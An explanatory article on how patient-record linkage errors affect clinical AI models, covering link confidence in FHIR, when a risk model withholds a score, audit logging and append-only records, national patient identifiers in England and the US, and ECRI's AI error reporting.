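FHIR already has fields for stating that two patient records concern the same person, including one that can hold a level of confidence. *MedBeads* (Nakajima, 2026), a design for storing records that AI systems read, proposes to build on these fields. Each hospital would keep its own file on the patient, and a signed link between the files would record who issued it, the evidence for it and its current status. If the link turned out to be wrong, staff would withdraw it and the files would stay unchanged. Nakajima has not yet built the linking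 part.

A model should receive unconfirmed records under their own heading, with the link probability attached. Mixing them with confirmed records can produce data that nobody recorded. Kaplan, Betancourt and Steorts (2018), in *Posterior Prototyping*, give an invented example of four linked records for one man, with blood pressures of 158, 149, 131 and 131. One option they consider is a composite record that averages the numbers, which here would give 142. If one reading belongs to another man, the average describes neither of them. They prefer to choose a representative record repeatedly across many plausible linkages and weight each record by how often it is chosen, a method better suited to research than to a patient's chart.

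It is unclear whether language models would take such a heading into account. ChatEHR's standing instructions would at least have to change, because they describe all the notes as one patient's.

### When a model should give no answer

A prediction model can average its predictions with and without the uncertain record, weighted by the probability that the link is correct. If John Smith's risk of kidney failure is 30% with the doubtful creatinine result and 2% without it, and the link has a 45% chance of being correct, the average is 0.45 × 30% + 0.55 × 2%, or 14.6%. Such averages may be well calibrated over many patients, but Smith's own risk is either 30% or 2%, and a second blood test would show which.

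A better rule is to compute the score with and without the doubtful result and compare both scores with the level at which doctors act. If that level is 10%, Smith's two scores lead to different decisions, so the model should withhold a single score, show both and ask for a new sample. If the scores were 14% and 18%, the doubtful result wouldn't change the decision and the model could answer normally. Five doubtful records would give 32 combinations, but a simple model can compute all of them in a moment.

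For a language model, the equivalent is to answer from the confirmed records, list what the unconfirmed ones would add, and decline to answer when the answer depends on them. For example, "The chart contains no heart disease, but a possible second record lists an irregular heartbeat" is a useful reply because it includes a warning that "No heart disease" would dangerously omit.

Withholding a score also has drawbacks. Linkage fails most often for people such as homeless patients, so a model that withholds its score whenever identity is in doubt will do so most often for them. A missing score also looks much like a low one on a crowded screen. The software should therefore show clearly that it has withheld a score, and send the case to someone who can establish the patient's identity. These steps don't help when the software detects no problem, as with a mislabelled tube whose details match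 the index perfectly.

### What remains after the charts are separated

Suppose records staff discover that the creatinine of 180 in John Smith's chart belongs to another man, and they move it. By then the kidney model has scored Smith three times, an AI assistant has drafted his discharge summary, a doctor has halved the dose of a drug that the kidneys clear, and developers have taken a data extract to train the next model. Moving the result does not correct any of these, just as Oracle Health's patch did not correct the VA's old prescription data.

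To find these consequences, the hospital needs to have stored certain things when each output was made:

| What to store | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The identifier and version of every record the model read | Finding each output that used the moved result |
| The link that brought each record into the chart, with its probability and the version of the matching rule | Finding other links that the same fault produced |
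| The model's version, settings and instructions | Running it again under the same conditions |
| The output itself | Keeping the text, because a language model may write something different the second time |
| Who saw the output, and the orders, notes and diagnosis codes that followed | Finding decisions to review |
| The training extracts that contain the record | Deciding whether to retrain |

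A search for outputs that used the moved result will find Smith's but miss the other man's, which were wrong because his record lacked the result. The hospital should therefore recompute every score for both men from the date of the error.

It should also use each chart as it stood on the day, with only the linkage error corrected, so that the review doesn't pick up patients who have simply grown older or sicker, as the QRISK2 lists did. If a score crosses the level at which doctors act, a doctor should review what happened to the patient.

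A person should decide whether to cancel an order, because the doctor may have had other reasons for it and cancelling it automatically could do harm. The author of a signed summary should add a correction to it. For training data, the response depends on the size of the fault. One wrong creatinine result among 100,000 patients can wait for the next scheduled retraining, but a matching rule that loses one clinic's death records is a reason to retrain now.

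### An append-only record

Most of that log is unusable if the record system overwrites old data. Nakajima proposes an append-only system, in which the software adds entries and never changes existing ones. Each entry's identifier is computed from its content, so any alteration would produce a different identifier. A correction is a new entry that points back to the old one and either amends or withdraws it. The current list of diagnoses, the connections between records and the search index sit in a separate layer, which the software can delete and rebuild. The system also keeps the rules behind each version of that layer, which is meant to let it reproduce what a model was shown on a given date.

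Nakajima tested the storage on 1,135 computer-generated patients with 961,578 entries. On one workstation, the software checked every entry in 6.5 seconds and rebuilt the derived layer in about two minutes. Rebuilding exposed a fault in which the program chose between candidate connections in a varying order, so two runs on the same data could keep different ones. After a fix, repeated runs gave identical connections.

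The system's handling of amendments and withdrawals matters most for linkage errors but had the least testing. Only small software tests covered it, because the artificial patients had no real chains of corrections. The reference software also lacks a complete safeguard against connecting entries from different patients, though Nakajima specifies one. No language model answered questions from the system, no hospital used it, and nobody has run it with more than about a thousand patients. It is also unclear how a store that never deletes would comply with laws that require deletion.

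Even a finished version would not detect that a hospital had consistently filed a result under the wrong person. It would preserve the mistake and the evidence needed to undo it. It also would not record what a doctor ordered after reading an answer, unless the EHR sent that back too.

While staff trace the consequences, someone has to decide whether the model keeps running. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) lists three powers a hospital should assign before it introduces a tool: the power to override it immediately, to suspend it across a unit, and to declare it safe to use again. If one chart mixes two patients' records, overriding the model's output for both is enough. If a new matching rule has joined hundreds of charts, the hospital should suspend the rule and every model that reads those charts.

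### Would a national number prevent this?

Giving every patient a lifelong identification number would remove much of the uncertainty. In the English hospital data, missed matches became rare as the recording of NHS numbers improved.

England's national service still cannot match records on the NHS number alone. Chan and colleagues explain that some records arrive without a number, and others have one that is invalid or does not match the other details. The service therefore also relies heavily on date of birth. If the date of birth is missing, the linkage fails automatically, and if it is wrong, the service can match the record only in a limited number of cases.

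The service stores records that match nobody on the national list separately, under their own identifiers, and tries to match later records to them. Some of these records contain so few details that the service may confuse one person with another. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the resulting identifiers are attached to more than 20 general practice registrations. A few of these may belong to people who move often, but others may combine several people, so Chan and colleagues advise researchers to consider excluding any identifier with 20 or more registrations.

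Having a national number also doesn't ensure that staff are treating the right person. Wrong blood in tube errors happen in Britain as well as in the United States, and the midwife who registered a pregnant woman under another patient's number worked in a country with NHS numbers. Scanning barcodes at the bedside and checking a second identifier are better safeguards against that risk.

The United States has no such number, and its government may not spend money on creating one. According to MGMA (2025), an association of medical practices, a clause known as Section 510 has kept the health department from adopting a standard for a national patient identifier for more than 25 years. Congress renews the clause in the annual spending bill. Patient ID Now, a coalition that opposes the ban, notes that the House of Representatives left the clause out of its bills from 2020 to 2023, but the ban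 survived. According to AMIA (2026), the coalition asked Congress in April 2026 to drop the clause from the 2027 bill, arguing that poor matching causes medical errors and endangers privacy. Repeal would only allow the department to start work, so hospitals would not get a number soon.

Federal rules on record software affect matching less directly. ONC certifies EHR products, and its standards cover the patient details that software must be able to record. According to ONC, developers had until 1 March 2026 to update their products to meet an earlier rule, which included new code lists for those details. By contrast, ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* describes this later rule as removing and revising requirements to reduce developers' costs, and as a basis for new standards on exchanging data through FHIR.

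The proposed version would have removed 34 of 60 requirements, according to Mondaq's *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark a Strategic Pivot in Federal Health IT Policy*. The 34 included audit reports and the "model card" that describes a prediction tool's sources and risks. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* also listed the patient details for revision. Those cuts would probably have had little effect on linkage, because they concerned items such as gender identity, which matching software seldom uses. Losing audit reports would matter more, because they can help trace who changed a chart. A hospital that wants matching probabilities, audit reports or a list of a model's inputs should write them into its contract with the supplier, whatever certification requires.

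### Reporting an error so that its cause can be found

In August 2026 ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates the safety of medical technology, extended its reporting network to errors and near misses involving AI. The network dates from 1972 and is free and confidential. ECRI's engineers and clinicians investigate each report, tell the sender what they found and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators of hazards. By November ECRI had begun to receive AI reports. Its president, Marcus Schabacker, said that the FDA had given it a contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in use, but he gave no timetable.

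ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers of quality, safety and risk. Over the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. About 9%, or 11 people, said an error had reached a patient or affected a decision. The survey is too small and informal to give an error rate, but a large "unsure" group would be expected if many wrong outputs look ordinary.

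A report that says "the AI gave a wrong kidney risk" will probably lead investigators to the model. To identify a linkage error, they need to compare the data at its source, in the chart and in the model's input:

| What the comparison shows | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The identity on the original message differs from the identity on the chart | False match or overlay |
| The identities agree, but a new sample or blood group does not fit the old one | Wrong blood in tube, or an older overlay |
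| The identity is right, but the code, unit or value changed on the way | Integration fault |
| The missing data sit under another identifier for the same person | Duplicate record or other missed match |
| The input was correct and complete | Model error |

The report therefore needs the saved output, the time it was produced, the model's version, the records it used, the identifiers that came with each record, and the index's history of merges and corrections. If staff have already repaired the chart, the report also needs a copy of the chart from before the repair. The version sent outside the hospital should replace names and patient numbers with codes that still show which records share an identity.

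Staff are unlikely to type all that into a form during a shift. An ECRI engineer quoted by TechNation recommends few required fields, prompts for key information and space for a free description. A report can be both quick to file and detailed if the nurse writes one sentence and the software attaches the rest. Answering the prompt "Could any of this belong to another patient?" would take a few seconds.

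The report also has to reach the people who can act on it. TechNation suggests sending copies to clinical engineering and risk management, and ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem* says ECRI notifies the manufacturer when it finds a hazard in a device. If the error came from a clerk merging records or from the hospital's own matching threshold, the manufacturer can't correct it, so the records department should get a copy the same day.
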